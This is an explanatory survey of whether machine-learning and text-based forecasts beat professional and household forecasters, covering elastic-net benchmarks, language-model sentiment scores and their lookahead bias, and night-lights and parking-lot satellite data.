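A machine that beats the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) is evidence against the panelists' rationality only if all the information it uses was available to them at the time, and it outperforms them for long enough that luck is an unlikely explanation. In *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2022) designed a machine to meet these conditions and compared its forecasts with those of professionals and households.

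### How the machine makes a forecast

The test covers year-ahead forecasts of inflation and GDP growth from the SPF, the Blue Chip survey of financial firms and the Michigan survey of households. The researchers repeat five steps for every quarter:

1. Collect what respondents could have seen before the survey deadline. This includes 92 macroeconomic series, using the figures available at the time, 147 monthly financial series, and 87 daily market series up to the day before the deadline.
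2. Condense these series into factors, then add other predictors such as recent inflation and earlier survey forecasts. This gives 68 predictors for inflation and 72 for GDP growth.
3. Fit the equation outcome = a + b × survey forecast + B × other predictors + remainder, using an elastic net, which combines the penalties of ridge and lasso.
4. Try different penalties, fitting periods of 6 to 15 years and checking periods of 3 to 7 years. Keep the combination that forecast best in the checking period, which ends before the forecast date.
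5. Forecast the next four quarters, then move forward one quarter and start again.

If respondents use all the information well, the best equation has a = 0, b = 1 and B = 0, so the machine should repeat the survey forecast. It is important to include that forecast because respondents may know things that aren't in any data set, such as their clients' plans.

Few panelists stay long enough for researchers to fit such an equation to each person. The average SPF inflation forecaster in the sample took part for only 18.5 quarters. Bianchi and colleagues therefore track positions in the ranking of forecasts, such as the median or the 90th percentile, and assume that respondents know roughly where they stand. SPF panelists can work this out from the Blue Chip results, which appear about two weeks before the SPF deadline, but households probably can't tell where their forecasts rank.

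### Results from 1995 to 2018

The table shows the machine's mean squared error (MSE) divided by that of the median survey forecast. The Blue Chip comparisons start in 1996 for GDP and 1997 for inflation.

| Survey and forecast | 1995–2018 | 2013–2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPF, inflation | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| SPF, GDP growth | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Blue Chip, inflation | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Blue Chip, GDP growth | 0.87 | 0.67 |
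| Michigan households, inflation | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Michigan households, GDP growth | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The machine was more accurate in every row. From 2013 to 2018, its MSE was 18 percent lower than the SPF median's for GDP growth and 37 percent lower for inflation. The paper describes the panelists as 18 and 37 percent "less accurate". The machine's root mean squared error (RMSE) was about 9 and 21 percent lower. Forecasters did badly in those years because they kept predicting more growth and inflation than occurred.

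Bianchi and colleagues argue that a forecaster who wants the lowest squared error should use the more accurate of two models, however uncertain the difference is, so they don't rely on significance tests. That is a sensible way to choose a forecast, but it doesn't rule out that the difference in accuracy is due to luck. The 94 SPF forecasts overlap and cover less than 24 years, and the right-hand column covers only about five.

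### Too much weight on judgment

For the median SPF forecast, b averaged 0.40 for inflation and 0.45 for GDP growth. The paper explains these low values by modeling a forecaster who combines public data with her own judgment.

Suppose public data imply 2 percent growth and her judgment implies 4 percent. The right weight on her judgment is 0.2, so the best forecast is 2.4 percent, but she uses 0.5 and forecasts 3 percent. The machine cannot observe her judgment directly, but her past forecasts and the outcomes show that she relies on it too much. The best weight on her forecast, b, is the right weight on her judgment divided by the weight she uses, or 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the forecast from public data gets the other 0.6. The machine therefore forecasts 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4 percent. Her judgment has some value, since b would be zero if it were useless.

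A low b can have causes other than overconfidence. A forecaster who uses the public data badly also gives her judgment too much relative weight. And if the elastic net's penalties apply to b, they could push it below 1 even for a rational forecaster.

The public information that forecasters neglected changed over time. During the Great Recession of 2007–2009, the median SPF inflation forecast gave too little weight to corporate credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier companies pay. From 2010 to 2015, it gave too little weight to Treasury yields. The machine often used a tenth or less of its predictors at any one time, but the set changed, so a short list chosen in advance would have worked less well.

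Bianchi and colleagues also tested whether forecasters' errors came from information scattered among them. They gave the machine every percentile's current forecast, which no panelist could have seen. This barely helped for the SPF, lowering the ratio from 0.85 to 0.82 for inflation and from 0.88 to 0.87 for GDP growth. That result counts against noisy private information as the main source of these errors. The added forecasts helped more with Blue Chip's GDP forecasts, where the ratio fell to 0.75.

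### Revisions and recessions

Forecast revisions were almost no help in improving forecasts. Bianchi and colleagues used Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression on revisions to correct SPF inflation forecasts out of sample, and the correction raised the forecasts' MSE by 29 to 69 percent, depending on the years used. When they added revisions to the machine's other predictors, the estimated coefficient on revisions was zero in 88 of 94 quarters.

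The early underreaction and later overreaction that Angeletos and colleagues found look much weaker when human forecasts are compared with the machine's forecasts rather than with what eventually happened. Even a machine using hundreds of data series therefore couldn't have avoided much of the apparent misjudgment at the time.

The clearest case is the Great Recession, when the machine's errors were about as large as the SPF panelists', and if anything slightly larger. For GDP, the machine had a special rule based on the yield curve, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. When the gap became unusually small or negative, the machine switched to forecasting the average growth that had followed such periods before. This worked before the 2001 recession, but the gap never shrank enough to trigger the rule before the Great Recession.

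### The same test on company earnings

Stock analysts forecast the earnings of thousands of companies, so a machine has far more observations to learn from than it does for GDP. Van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023), in *Man versus Machine Learning*, trained a random forest on past earnings, share prices, 67 financial ratios, four macroeconomic series and the analysts' own forecasts. They used it to forecast earnings from one quarter to two years ahead, and measured analysts' bias as the analysts' forecast minus the machine's.

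Analysts were too optimistic on average, and more so at longer horizons. Companies with the most overoptimistic forecasts later had lower stock returns, and their managers tended to issue more shares, as if they knew investors were overpaying. Van Binsbergen and colleagues also reported that their random forest beat the analysts while linear models did not, and that their method had no data leakage.

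Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025), in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, disputed this. Trading against the analysts' predicted errors had seemed to earn 1.54 percent a month beyond the normal reward for risk, or about 20 percent a year. They traced the profit to information from after the forecast date, and it disappeared when they removed that information. Linear models were then as accurate as the random forest and more profitable. Van Binsbergen and colleagues posted a corrigendum in January 2025, according to the references in *Expectations Matter*, another study of machine earnings forecasts.

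Such leakage is easy to overlook. For example, companies publish December-quarter earnings weeks after the quarter ends, so a model that forecasts in early January must not train on them, even though a database may list them under December. The criticism removes the evidence that a random forest was needed, but it doesn't show that analysts were unbiased.

A different problem is that machine forecasts can fail the rationality tests economists use on people. In *Behavioral Machine Learning* (2023), revisions to ridge, boosting and random forest forecasts of earnings predicted those forecasts' errors, often in much the same way as analysts' revisions predicted theirs.

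Suppose news should raise a forecast by 1 point, but the penalty in a ridge regression reduces the estimated effect to 0.8. The forecast rises by 0.8 and is still 0.2 too low, so a regression of errors on revisions gives 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which looks like underreaction. The penalty can still be worth having because it makes the model fit less noise. At longer horizons, noise in the data matters more and can turn the coefficient negative, which looks like overreaction. People with limited data might have good reasons to make the same errors, so predictable errors alone don't show that a forecaster is careless.

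### Could anyone have used the machine at the time?

Statisticians introduced the elastic net in 2005, ten years after the macroeconomic comparison begins. The strict definition of rational expectations makes no exception for methods that didn't yet exist, but a more accurate machine forecast doesn't show that an economist in 1995 could reasonably have done better.

Bianchi and colleagues reply that the machine's lead was largest after 2013, when professionals had plenty of computing power. That weakens the excuse that they lacked it, but those years also suited the method. Growth and inflation stayed lower than forecasters expected, and a machine fitted only to the last 6 to 15 years of data adjusts quickly to such a change. A forecaster who expected growth to return to older rates would have been less accurate than the machine, but not obviously foolish.

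Researchers can also introduce hindsight through their choice of predictors. *Real Time ML* (2024) gives the example of asset growth. Companies whose assets grow quickly tend to have low stock returns later, but investors could hardly have singled out this predictor before researchers published the finding in the mid-2000s. A test that includes it in a machine's forecasts for 1990 therefore exaggerates what an investor could have earned. Journals make the problem worse by favoring predictors that did well in past data.

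Bianchi and colleagues were careful about this. They defended the yield-curve rule by citing research available by the mid-1990s. They left out a rule based on credit spreads, which would have done well in 2007, because earlier studies had found that spreads were weak predictors of recessions. But their results still depend on choices that a forecaster in 1995 might have made differently. The next table shows the ratio of the machine's MSE to the SPF's for 1995–2018 when one feature changes. Most of the figures come from the paper's online appendix.

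| Version | Inflation | GDP growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main version | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Compared with the mean forecast, not the median | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Without the yield-curve rule | – | 0.96 |
| Standard cross-validation | 1.04 or 1.10 | – |
| Revised data instead of real-time data | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Two thirds of the gain for GDP growth comes from a rule that operated before a single recession. Bianchi and colleagues argue that leaving it out would ignore something forecasters knew, which is fair, but one success is little evidence of a lasting advantage. (Their appendix also gives a ratio of 0.67 for 2013–2018 without the rule, against 0.82 in the main paper. The rule was inactive in those years, so the two figures should match.)

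The machine forecasts inflation less accurately than the panelists if researchers tune it by standard cross-validation, which uses later data to help predict earlier data. Bianchi and colleagues had good reason to avoid this, but cross-validation was generally competitive in Goulet Coulombe and colleagues' tests, so a forecaster in 1995 couldn't have been sure which method to use.

The machine's lead over forecasters far from the consensus is much larger. Its MSE for inflation was 44 percent lower than that of the 5th percentile of SPF forecasts and 53 percent lower than that of the 95th. These forecasters could have done better without an elastic net by moving towards the previous consensus, as in Eva and Winkler's most reliable correction. The comparison is therefore good evidence that outlying forecasters neglected useful public information, but weaker evidence that the median forecaster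 did.

### Data that include the pandemic

Lee (2025), in *Belief Distortions and Unemployment Fluctuations*, extended the approach to 2005–2023 with a neural network that processes data in time order. Its inputs were economic, financial and text data, along with the survey forecasts. The network predicted S&P 500 earnings more accurately than analysts did, and stock returns more accurately than surveyed chief financial officers did. Its advantage grew as the forecast horizon lengthened from one year to five.

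Analysts overreacted in this test. When they raised their forecast of earnings growth five years ahead by 1 point, it tended to be about 0.97 points too high. The network's revisions didn't predict its errors, unlike those of the models in *Behavioral Machine Learning*. Lee takes this as support for using the network as a rational benchmark. He also found that companies hired more when analysts were more optimistic about them than the network was, so the difference seems to capture something that matters for decisions.

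The five-year results are less certain than they look. The period contains fewer than four non-overlapping five-year spans. The standard errors allow for correlation between errors up to four quarters apart, but five-year forecasts overlap for up to twenty quarters. The accuracy figures are also averages over the whole period, so they don't show whether the network kept its lead after COVID. In Goulet Coulombe's comparison, the SPF beat all the machine models at forecasting unemployment a year ahead after the pandemic, so a lead from calmer years may not last.

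### Combining people and machines

If a machine is more accurate on average, the human forecast can still improve it, provided the two make different mistakes. Let V_m and V_s be the mean squared errors of the machine and the survey, and C the average product of their errors. A forecast that gives the machine a weight w and the survey 1 − w has an MSE of

w²V_m + (1 − w)²V_s + 2w(1 − w)C,

which is smallest when w = (V_s − C)/(V_m + V_s − 2C).

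For the SPF median, Bianchi and colleagues found that the best w was 0.68 for inflation and 0.83 for GDP growth. With V_s set to 1, these weights imply an MSE of about 0.81 for the combined inflation forecast, compared with 0.85 for the machine alone. The gain for GDP growth is negligible. Both weights come from the full period, so a forecaster at the time would probably have gained less. The machine already uses the survey forecast as an input, so averaging the two adds less than it otherwise would.

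Stock analysts may have more to contribute, because they can learn things about a company that don't appear in its accounts. Their forecasts were among the most important inputs to the random forest of van Binsbergen and colleagues. *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2022) also found that analysts and AI complement each other in producing accurate forecasts. Analysts caught up with the machines over time, especially once alternative data was available on the companies they followed and their employers had built up AI capabilities. As more forecasters use AI, surveys will increasingly record joint forecasts by people and machines, and a machine's past advantage over people will be a weaker guide to its current one.

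## Forecasting from news and other text

News might improve economic forecasts because it is available sooner than official statistics. Newspapers report layoffs and factory closures the next morning, while Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, publishes a preliminary estimate of GDP 30 days after a quarter ends and a fuller one after 45 days. Turrell, Kalamara and colleagues give two more reasons in *Machine learning the news for better macroeconomic forecasting*. Journalists write about threats that no statistic was designed to record, and what people read may change how they spend and invest.

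Newspapers are also public, so they belong to every forecaster's information set. If a model using newspaper text could reliably beat the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), the panelists would have neglected information that was available to them.

### Turning sentences into numbers

The simplest method counts words from a list. Take two invented headlines:

- Inflation fell, easing fears of a recession.
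- Growth fell, despite strong hopes of a recovery.

Suppose the list treats "strong", "hopes" and "recovery" as positive and "fell", "fears" and "recession" as negative. The score is the number of positive words minus the number of negative ones, divided by the total number of words. The first headline has three negative words out of seven, so it scores −0.43. The second has three positive words and one negative out of eight, so it scores +0.25. Both scores have the wrong sign because the count leaves out what fell and what happened to the fears.

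Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan (2024), in *Forecasting GDP in Europe with Textual Data*, reduce this problem by using grammar. Their program finds a topic such as "economy" in a sentence and scores only the words that describe it, each on a scale from −1 to 1. It reverses the sign for words attached to "unemployment". A French newspaper's sentence about the country's worst recession since 1968 scored −0.98 for France, and the program ignored the second half of the sentence, which was about Italy. Some odd scores remain, such as a positive one for the word "interest", which makes rising interest rates count as good news. A regression can correct for this with a negative coefficient if the error is consistent.

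A topic model measures what the news is about instead of its tone. It finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same articles and treats each article as a mixture of these groups. Ellingsen, Larsen and Thorsrud (2020), in *News media vs. FRED-MD for macroeconomic forecasting*, used 80 topics and chose names for them, such as "Personal finance", "Petroleum" and "Fear". Each topic's share of the month's coverage becomes a data series. If oil normally takes up 2 percent of the news and this month takes up 6 percent, the series triples, whether oil prices rose or fell. The forecasting model then estimates what such a change usually means for the economy.

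Researchers can also estimate each word's weight from the outcome they want to predict, such as unemployment, instead of deciding in advance whether a word like "redundancies" is negative. Turrell and colleagues did this by feeding counts of many economic words into a neural network. The methods that worked spread the weight across many words, as ridge regression does, rather than concentrating it on a few.

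The newest method uses a language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) give the model a passage and a question with two possible one-word answers, then compare the probabilities of those answers. For example, the question might be whether the economic outlook is better or worse. For the first headline, the model might give "better" a probability of 0.80 and "worse" 0.10. The score is the logarithm of their ratio, ln(0.80/0.10) = 2.08. For the second headline, with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.70, the score is −1.95.

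The model may assign a higher probability to one answer whatever the passage says. To correct for this, the researchers ask the same question with "N/A" in place of the passage. If the two answers then have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.30, the bias is ln(0.40/0.30) = 0.29. Subtracting it from the two headlines' scores leaves 1.79 and −2.23, which both have the right sign.

In *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models*, Mavillonio, Borgioli and colleagues (2026) had 444 people rate the tone of 588 financial news articles. Scores from FinBERT, a language model adapted to financial text, had a correlation of about 0.75 with the human ratings, compared with about 0.70 for two word-list scores.

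The correlations are a fairer comparison than the study's sorting of articles into negative, neutral and positive, which makes the gap look far larger. On a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, FinBERT gets about 0.67 and the word lists 0.19. But the study counted an article as positive only if it scored above 0.33 and as negative only if it scored below −0.33. One of the word lists classified every article as neutral because all its scores fell between −0.18 and 0.25. The correlations suggest that FinBERT measures tone modestly better, but they don't show whether this improves forecasts.

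### What the benchmark already knows

Forecasts that use text can beat an autoregression fairly easily, but it is harder for text to improve a model that already includes official data, surveys and financial prices.

Turrell and colleagues applied that harder test to the UK in a 2022 paper. They used half a million articles from the *Daily Mail*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Guardian* to forecast GDP, unemployment, inflation and other variables up to nine months ahead. Their benchmark already included output, jobs, inflation, and business and household expectations. The vast majority of the established text indices, such as those built from word lists, didn't improve on that benchmark. Their neural network did, whichever newspaper it used, but they give no single figure for the gain.

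Ellingsen and colleagues compared forecasts based on 22.5 million articles from Dow Jones's news services, including the *Wall Street Journal*, with forecasts based on the official and financial series in FRED-MD. They forecast growth in consumption, investment and GDP from 1996 to early 2020. For each variable, they made nine comparisons, covering the current quarter and the next two, with the information available at the end of each of the current quarter's three months. News produced the best consumption forecasts in seven of the nine, and the FRED-MD series produced the best investment forecasts in all nine. The GDP forecasts did not differ significantly.

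The table shows the range of relative RMSEs for the best news model over the nine cases.

| Growth in | Compared with an autoregression | Compared with the SPF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumption | 0.86–0.94 | 1.09–1.20 |
| GDP | 0.93–1.00 | 1.13–1.39 |
| Investment | 0.88–1.05 | 1.38–1.54 |

Using news reduced the forecast error for consumption by 6 to 14 percent compared with the autoregression, but hardly helped with GDP. The professional forecasters were more accurate than the news models in every case, though for consumption the difference was mostly too small to rule out chance. This was despite the researchers favoring the news models by picking the best one for each case after seeing the results. So there is no sign here that the forecasters neglected what was in the newspapers.

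The European evidence is more favorable. Barbaglia and colleagues scored 27 million articles from 26 newspapers in Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the UK. Their benchmark used past GDP, industrial production, consumer prices, unemployment and six European Commission confidence surveys. Adding news about a single topic cut the mean squared error of GDP forecasts by more than 20 percent in several countries at some horizons, or about 11 percent in root mean squared error. The gains were largest in Spain, France and Italy. In Germany and the UK, only news about the financial sector ever improved forecasts by more than 10 percent.

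A few large gains at some horizons would turn up by chance, because six topics, five countries and 33 horizons make 990 combinations, tested on only 52 quarters. Barbaglia and colleagues therefore also tested many horizons jointly. For the longer horizons, news about unemployment passed this joint test in Spain and France, and news about monetary policy passed it in Spain and Italy, but no topic passed it in the UK. The benchmark contained no share prices or interest rates, so some of what financial news added may already have been visible in the markets.

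*(Almost) 200 Years of News-Based Economic Sentiment* (van Binsbergen, Bryzgalova and colleagues, 2024) uses a much longer record, measuring the tone of about a billion articles in 13,000 US local newspapers from 1850 to 2019. This measure predicts growth in GDP, consumption and employment even after controlling for commonly used predictors, and a state's newspapers help predict that state's economy. The record covers many more recessions than any survey does, an advantage most studies of big data lack. But news coverage has become steadily more negative in every state over the past half century, so a forecaster who compared today's tone with that of the 1960s would expect a recession most of the time.

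Van Binsbergen and colleagues also found that newspaper sentiment moves before the SPF consensus. This fits the evidence that the consensus responds slowly to news. It is also consistent with the SPF forecasting better than Ellingsen and colleagues' news models, because panelists can be slow to use what they read and still know much that newspapers don't report.

### Crises and the early weeks of a quarter

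Turrell and colleagues found that text improved forecasts most in periods of stress, such as the global financial crisis. Ellingsen and colleagues similarly found that news predicted consumption and GDP better than official data did during and after the Great Recession, although it had already predicted consumption better before then. Official series arrive late and describe the previous month or quarter, which matters much more when the economy is collapsing than when it is steady.

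The professional forecasters in the SPF did even better than the news models during the Great Recession, which accounts for almost all of their advantage in forecasting current-quarter consumption. They could change their whole approach when Lehman Brothers failed, which a model fitted to decades of ordinary quarters could not do.

News also helps more when little other data is available. In Ellingsen and colleagues' tests, one of the models using official data forecast current-quarter consumption with roughly 20 percent less error in the third month than in the first, as figures came in. The news forecasts barely improved over the quarter, so their advantage was greatest at the start of the quarter and in forecasts of later quarters. Barbaglia and colleagues likewise found the largest gains in forecasts one to four quarters ahead.

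### Language models as readers

De Bondt and Sun's *Enhancing GDP nowcasts with ChatGPT* used about two pages of text a month, whereas newspaper studies need millions of articles. The text came from the short press releases for the purchasing managers' index (PMI), a monthly survey of around 5,000 euro area companies. De Bondt and Sun asked ChatGPT to score economic activity in each release from −4 to +4, then used the quarter's average score to correct two estimates of GDP growth that are hard to improve on. The first was the projection by staff at the European Central Bank (ECB) and the euro area's national central banks. The second was Eurostat's first estimate, for which the aim was to predict Eurostat's later revision.

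The corrections are small. When four extreme quarters are excluded, each point of the score adds about 0.05 percentage points to the staff projection of quarterly growth, so a fairly strong score of +2 adds about 0.1. In out-of-sample tests from 2016 to 2022, the correction reduced the RMSE by an average of 8 to 9 percent relative to the staff projections and 17 to 18 percent relative to the first estimate. These gains are impressive because the benchmarks already include surveys, official data and expert judgment.

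However, these averages leave out 2023 and 2024, when the corrected forecasts did worse than both benchmarks. De Bondt and Sun explain that the benchmarks' errors were exceptionally small in those years, so even a slight miscorrection looks bad by comparison. That's true, but a forecaster in 2022 couldn't have known to stop using the score.

The press releases helped most once the quarter was over, unlike newspaper articles. With only the first one or two months' releases, the score usually added nothing significant. This is probably because the releases describe what companies did that month, whereas newspaper articles also discuss what may happen next. Releases from service companies matter a lot because official figures on services arrive especially late.

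Other recent studies use easier tests. In *Parsing the pulse*, Kwon, Park and colleagues (2025) used language models to measure growth and inflation sentiment in US news and to separate it into causes such as supply and demand. Their indices improve the forecasts of simple statistical models, which is the easier of the two tests. SUERF's *Measuring economic outlook in the news* describes a Swiss indicator that forecast GDP growth better than business and consumer surveys did between 1999 and 2025. It also beat a word-list index built from the same articles. Beating each survey separately is a stronger result than beating an autoregression, but it doesn't show that the indicator would add much to a model with all the surveys.

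*Wage Sentiment Indices Derived from Survey Comments via Large Language Models* (Sone, 2025) applied the method to wages in Japan. Every month, a government survey collects comments from people in economically sensitive jobs, such as shop managers. The comments appear about two weeks after the survey month, while official wage figures take about two months. Several language models sorted the comments into those suggesting rising, falling or unchanged wages. If 30 of every 100 comments point to rising wages and 10 to falling wages, the index is 20.

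The language models' indices helped predict wage growth one to three months ahead, beyond what past wage growth could predict, and did so more consistently than an index based on word counts. But these tests were only in-sample, and the comparison somewhat favored the language models. They had learned from text written up to two decades after some of the comments, while Sone chose the words to count for each month using only earlier data.

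Social media provide text even sooner. *Learning Inflation Narratives from Reddit* (Saito and Tsugawa, 2026) used a language model to classify posts about food, cars, housing, travel and saving money by whether they described rising or falling prices. The resulting monthly score had a correlation of 0.91 with the US consumer price index from 2012 to 2022. This correlation is much less informative than it seems, because the price level rises almost every year and any two series that rise together over time will be highly correlated. Forecasters need to predict the inflation rate, and the study doesn't report how accurately the score would have done so.

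In the strictest recent test, which was also the least encouraging, Arunkumar and colleagues had language models score 429 statements and minutes of the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. They added the scores to forecasts of current-quarter GDP growth and inflation for 2012–2024, using only the data published by each date. After they allowed for the number of tests, no model's scores reliably improved the forecasts. Nor did any of them improve on the SPF, the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow or a similar nowcast from the New York Fed. This result may not apply to other kinds of text. Thousands of analysts study every word the Federal Reserve publishes, so professional forecasts probably already reflect any useful information in these documents.

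### When the model has read what happened next

Suppose a newspaper reported in early September 2008 that Lehman Brothers was talking to possible investors. A reader at the time might have found this neutral, or even mildly reassuring. But a language model trained on thousands of articles from the following years that mention Lehman alongside "bankruptcy" and "crisis" may score the report as terrible news. A historical index built from such scores then falls before the economy does, and seems to have predicted the crash.

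*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes how this happens in training. The training text often includes both the original news and later articles about how markets reacted, so the model learns, for example, that a certain loan announcement came before a sharp rise in the share price. This data leakage is harder to remove than a wrongly dated figure in a database because it is spread across the model's weights.

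It can also damage forecasts made today. Suppose a forecasting equation gives past scores a weight of 0.3 because they benefit from hindsight, when the right weight without hindsight would be only 0.1. New articles are scored without hindsight, since nobody has yet written about what followed them. The equation still gives their scores a weight of 0.3, so its forecasts react to the news three times as strongly as they should.

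Arunkumar and colleagues measured how much language models had memorized by giving them only a date and asking whether US growth in that quarter was above 2 percent. Their measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one. Guessing should give 0.5, but a model whose training text ended in 2011 scored 0.60 for quarters from 2012 on, which that text can't have covered. The model may associate some kinds of dates with strong growth. Comparing a modern model's score with 0.5 would therefore exaggerate how much it had memorized.

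Seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83 on all quarters from 2000 to 2024. For comparison, the researchers tested a family of models, using for each quarter a version trained only on earlier text, and it scored 0.48. Six of the seven modern models did significantly better than that. They seem to have learned which years were strong, although the test couldn't show whether they remembered individual quarters. The largest had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards, and bigger models generally memorize more.

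When the GDP forecasts used scores from models with this memory instead of models without later knowledge, their RMSE changed by anything from a 0.9 percent increase to a 3.4 percent reduction. With only 50 quarters, the test could reliably detect only reductions of at least about 9 to 13 percent. It could therefore miss contamination that lowers the RMSE by a few percent, which is as large as many of the gains that text studies report.

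The effect is clear in stock returns, which provide far more observations. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares models whose training text stops at the end of successive years. When the training text extended past the outcomes, the models' sentiment scores predicted returns better, by about a quarter of a percentage point for a typical difference in sentiment.

De Bondt and Sun can't rule out contamination either. They told ChatGPT to clear all prior contexts, but this can't erase what it learned in training. Arunkumar and colleagues cite research in which models told to ignore later knowledge still didn't come close to behaving as if they lacked it. The score did badly in 2023 and 2024, which are also the years its training data covered least. Two unusual years are too few to tell whether the score did worse because the model had less hindsight or because the benchmarks' errors were small.

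The cleanest remedy is to train a separate model for each date. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents instruction-following models trained only on text up to a fixed year, the earliest being 1999. They are much less capable than the best current models, so if they extract less information from a document, the cause may be weaker comprehension rather than a lack of hindsight. *NoLBERT* (2025) restricts training to text from 1976 to 1995, which also avoids confusion from words that change their meaning. For example, "running a program" meant organizing an event in the early 1900s and executing computer code by the end of the century.

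Hindsight can contaminate older methods too, because someone who writes a word list today knows that "subprime" became a bad word. Ellingsen and colleagues avoided this by fitting their topic model only to articles from before 1996, when their test began, and never updating it. Their results are safer from hindsight than most, but their topics couldn't adapt to anything that journalists first wrote about after 1995.

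## Forecasting from satellite images, web searches, payments and price records

Forecasters want satellite images of the Earth at night, counts of Google searches, records of card payments, and the thousands of individual prices that statistical offices collect every month. These data are more detailed than figures like GDP, and many arrive weeks earlier. To use them, a researcher condenses them into a regular series, estimates how that series has moved with the official figure, and assumes the relationship will continue.

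### Night lights as a measure of output

A common type of satellite image divides the world into squares about a kilometer across and gives each square a brightness from 0 to 63. After filtering out clouds and fires, researchers add up the brightness within a country's borders. People and businesses usually use more light as they get richer, so growth in total brightness roughly indicates economic growth.

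In 2012, Vernon Henderson, Adam Storeygard and David Weil used satellite images of lights at night to measure past growth, not to forecast it. Official GDP figures contain errors, for example because they miss informal work. Estimates based on lights also contain errors, because some industries produce more light than others. But the two kinds of error are largely unrelated, so an average of the two measures can be more accurate than either alone.

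The formula for combining a survey forecast with a machine's also gives the best weights for combining official growth figures with estimates from lights. If the errors in the two are unrelated and have variances U for official growth and L for the lights estimate, the lights estimate gets a weight of U/(U + L), and the weighted average has an error variance of UL/(U + L).

Suppose the estimate from lights typically misses by 3 percentage points. If a country's official figures also miss by 3 points, each measure gets half the weight and the typical error of the combined estimate falls to 2.1 points. If the official figures miss by 1 point, lights get a weight of 10 percent and the error falls only to 0.95 points.

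Henderson and his co-authors found that, for countries with poor national accounts, the best estimate of growth gave roughly equal weight to official figures and night-time lights. Their estimates differed from official growth rates by up to 3 percentage points a year. In countries with good statistics, lights add very little to what official figures already show about past growth.

### Forecasting growth from lights

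*Forecasting GDP growth from outer space* (Galimberti, 2020) gives two reasons why night lights might improve growth forecasts. First, they can help correct errors in official growth figures. If official growth was 2 percent but lights point to 4, true growth was probably somewhere in between. Growth tends to persist, so the forecast for next year should be higher than the official figure alone implies. Second, lights can show construction before production starts. General Motors, for example, began building a factory in Gravataí, Brazil, in 1997, and it produced its first cars in 2000.

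Galimberti added the previous year's growth in lights to an autoregression for each of 167 countries, using annual data for 1992–2013. Adding lights reduced the in-sample RMSE by an average of 3 to 9 percent, depending on the indicator.

On average, about 85 percent of the light signals in a country had no significant correlation with national GDP, so one type of indicator counted only the places where lights had moved with it. When Galimberti chose these places using data from the whole period, which no forecaster could have had at the time, the average gain rose to 37 percent.

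The out-of-sample results were weaker. Lights improved the forecasts for about 46 percent of countries, averaged across the indicators. The first of these forecasts, for 2001, relied on fewer than ten yearly observations per country, very few for estimating an extra coefficient. When the places were chosen in hindsight, lights gave significant improvements in more than 76 percent of countries.

Lights also forecast better in countries with better national statistics, although they help most in measuring output where statistics are poor. This is probably because Galimberti scored the forecasts against official GDP. If those figures are mostly noise, even a perfect measure of true growth would predict them badly.

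### Forecasting US exports

In *Forecasting Current-Quarter U.S. Exports Using Satellite Data*, a Kansas City Fed study, Nie and Oksol (2018) used satellite data on lights to estimate demand in 22 countries that buy about 70 percent of US exports. Foreign GDP is the usual measure of that demand, but most countries publish it one or two quarters late. The table shows the RMSE, in percentage points, of forecasts of current-quarter export growth.

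| Exports to | No change, quarterly | Foreign GDP, quarterly | Lights, quarterly | No change, monthly | Lights, monthly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 22 countries | 2.20 | 2.89 | 3.06 | 2.28 | 1.33 |
| Advanced economies | 3.23 | 3.06 | 4.05 | 2.14 | 1.28 |
| Developing economies | 4.13 | 4.06 | 3.11 | 3.27 | 2.00 |

With quarterly data, night-time lights were more accurate than GDP for developing economies and less accurate for advanced ones. This fits the evidence that lights are most useful where official figures are poor.

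The monthly lights model did best for every group of countries, but its lead over the GDP model exaggerates the value of lights, because the monthly models already included actual exports for the first month or two of the quarter and the GDP model did not. The monthly no-change forecast is a fairer benchmark because it used the same export figures. But the lights model also used exchange rates, so lights may not explain all of its advantage over that benchmark.

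The lights model's advantage over the monthly no-change forecast nearly disappeared once a second month of exports was known. The ratio of its RMSE to that of the no-change forecast rose from 0.48 with one month known to 0.98 with two.

These figures all come from only eight quarters. If forecast errors are independent and follow a bell curve, an RMSE calculated from n of them has a standard error of roughly 1/√(2n) of its value. For eight quarters that is 25 percent, so an RMSE of 2 points is compatible with a true value from about 1 to 3.

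### Cars in retailers' parking lots

Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, used to fly over parking lots and count cars to see how stores were doing. Since 2011, RS Metrics has sold daily car counts from satellite images. Investors pay hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for such data.

In *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data*, Katona, Painter and colleagues (2025) studied these counts at about 67,000 stores of 44 large US retailers from 2011 to 2017. For each retailer and quarter, they divided the number of parked cars by the number of spaces, then calculated the change from a year earlier at the same stores. At Target, for example, the share of spaces filled fell by about 2 percent, from 26.9 percent in the third quarter of 2015 to 26.4 percent in the third quarter of 2016.

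The car counts cover only 58 percent of the average retailer's stores and exclude underground parking. They also miss evening shoppers, because the satellites pass over between late morning and early afternoon. Clouds, haze or trees often hide some of the cars.

Even so, the counts helped predict sales. When growth in the share of filled spaces was one standard deviation (about 5 percentage points) higher, growth in same-store sales was 0.8 points higher, after allowing for the previous quarter's sales growth and the company's stock return. A fall in parking predicted sales nearly three times as strongly as an equal rise did. But past sales growth had an effect about five times as large as that of the car counts.

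The counts were more valuable for trading, because share prices already reflected past sales. In the three days around an earnings report, shares of the retailers with the strongest parking growth returned 1.7 percent more than comparable shares, while those with the weakest growth returned 3.1 percent less. An investor who bought the strong group and bet against the weak one would have gained nearly 4.8 percent per report, before the cost of the data.

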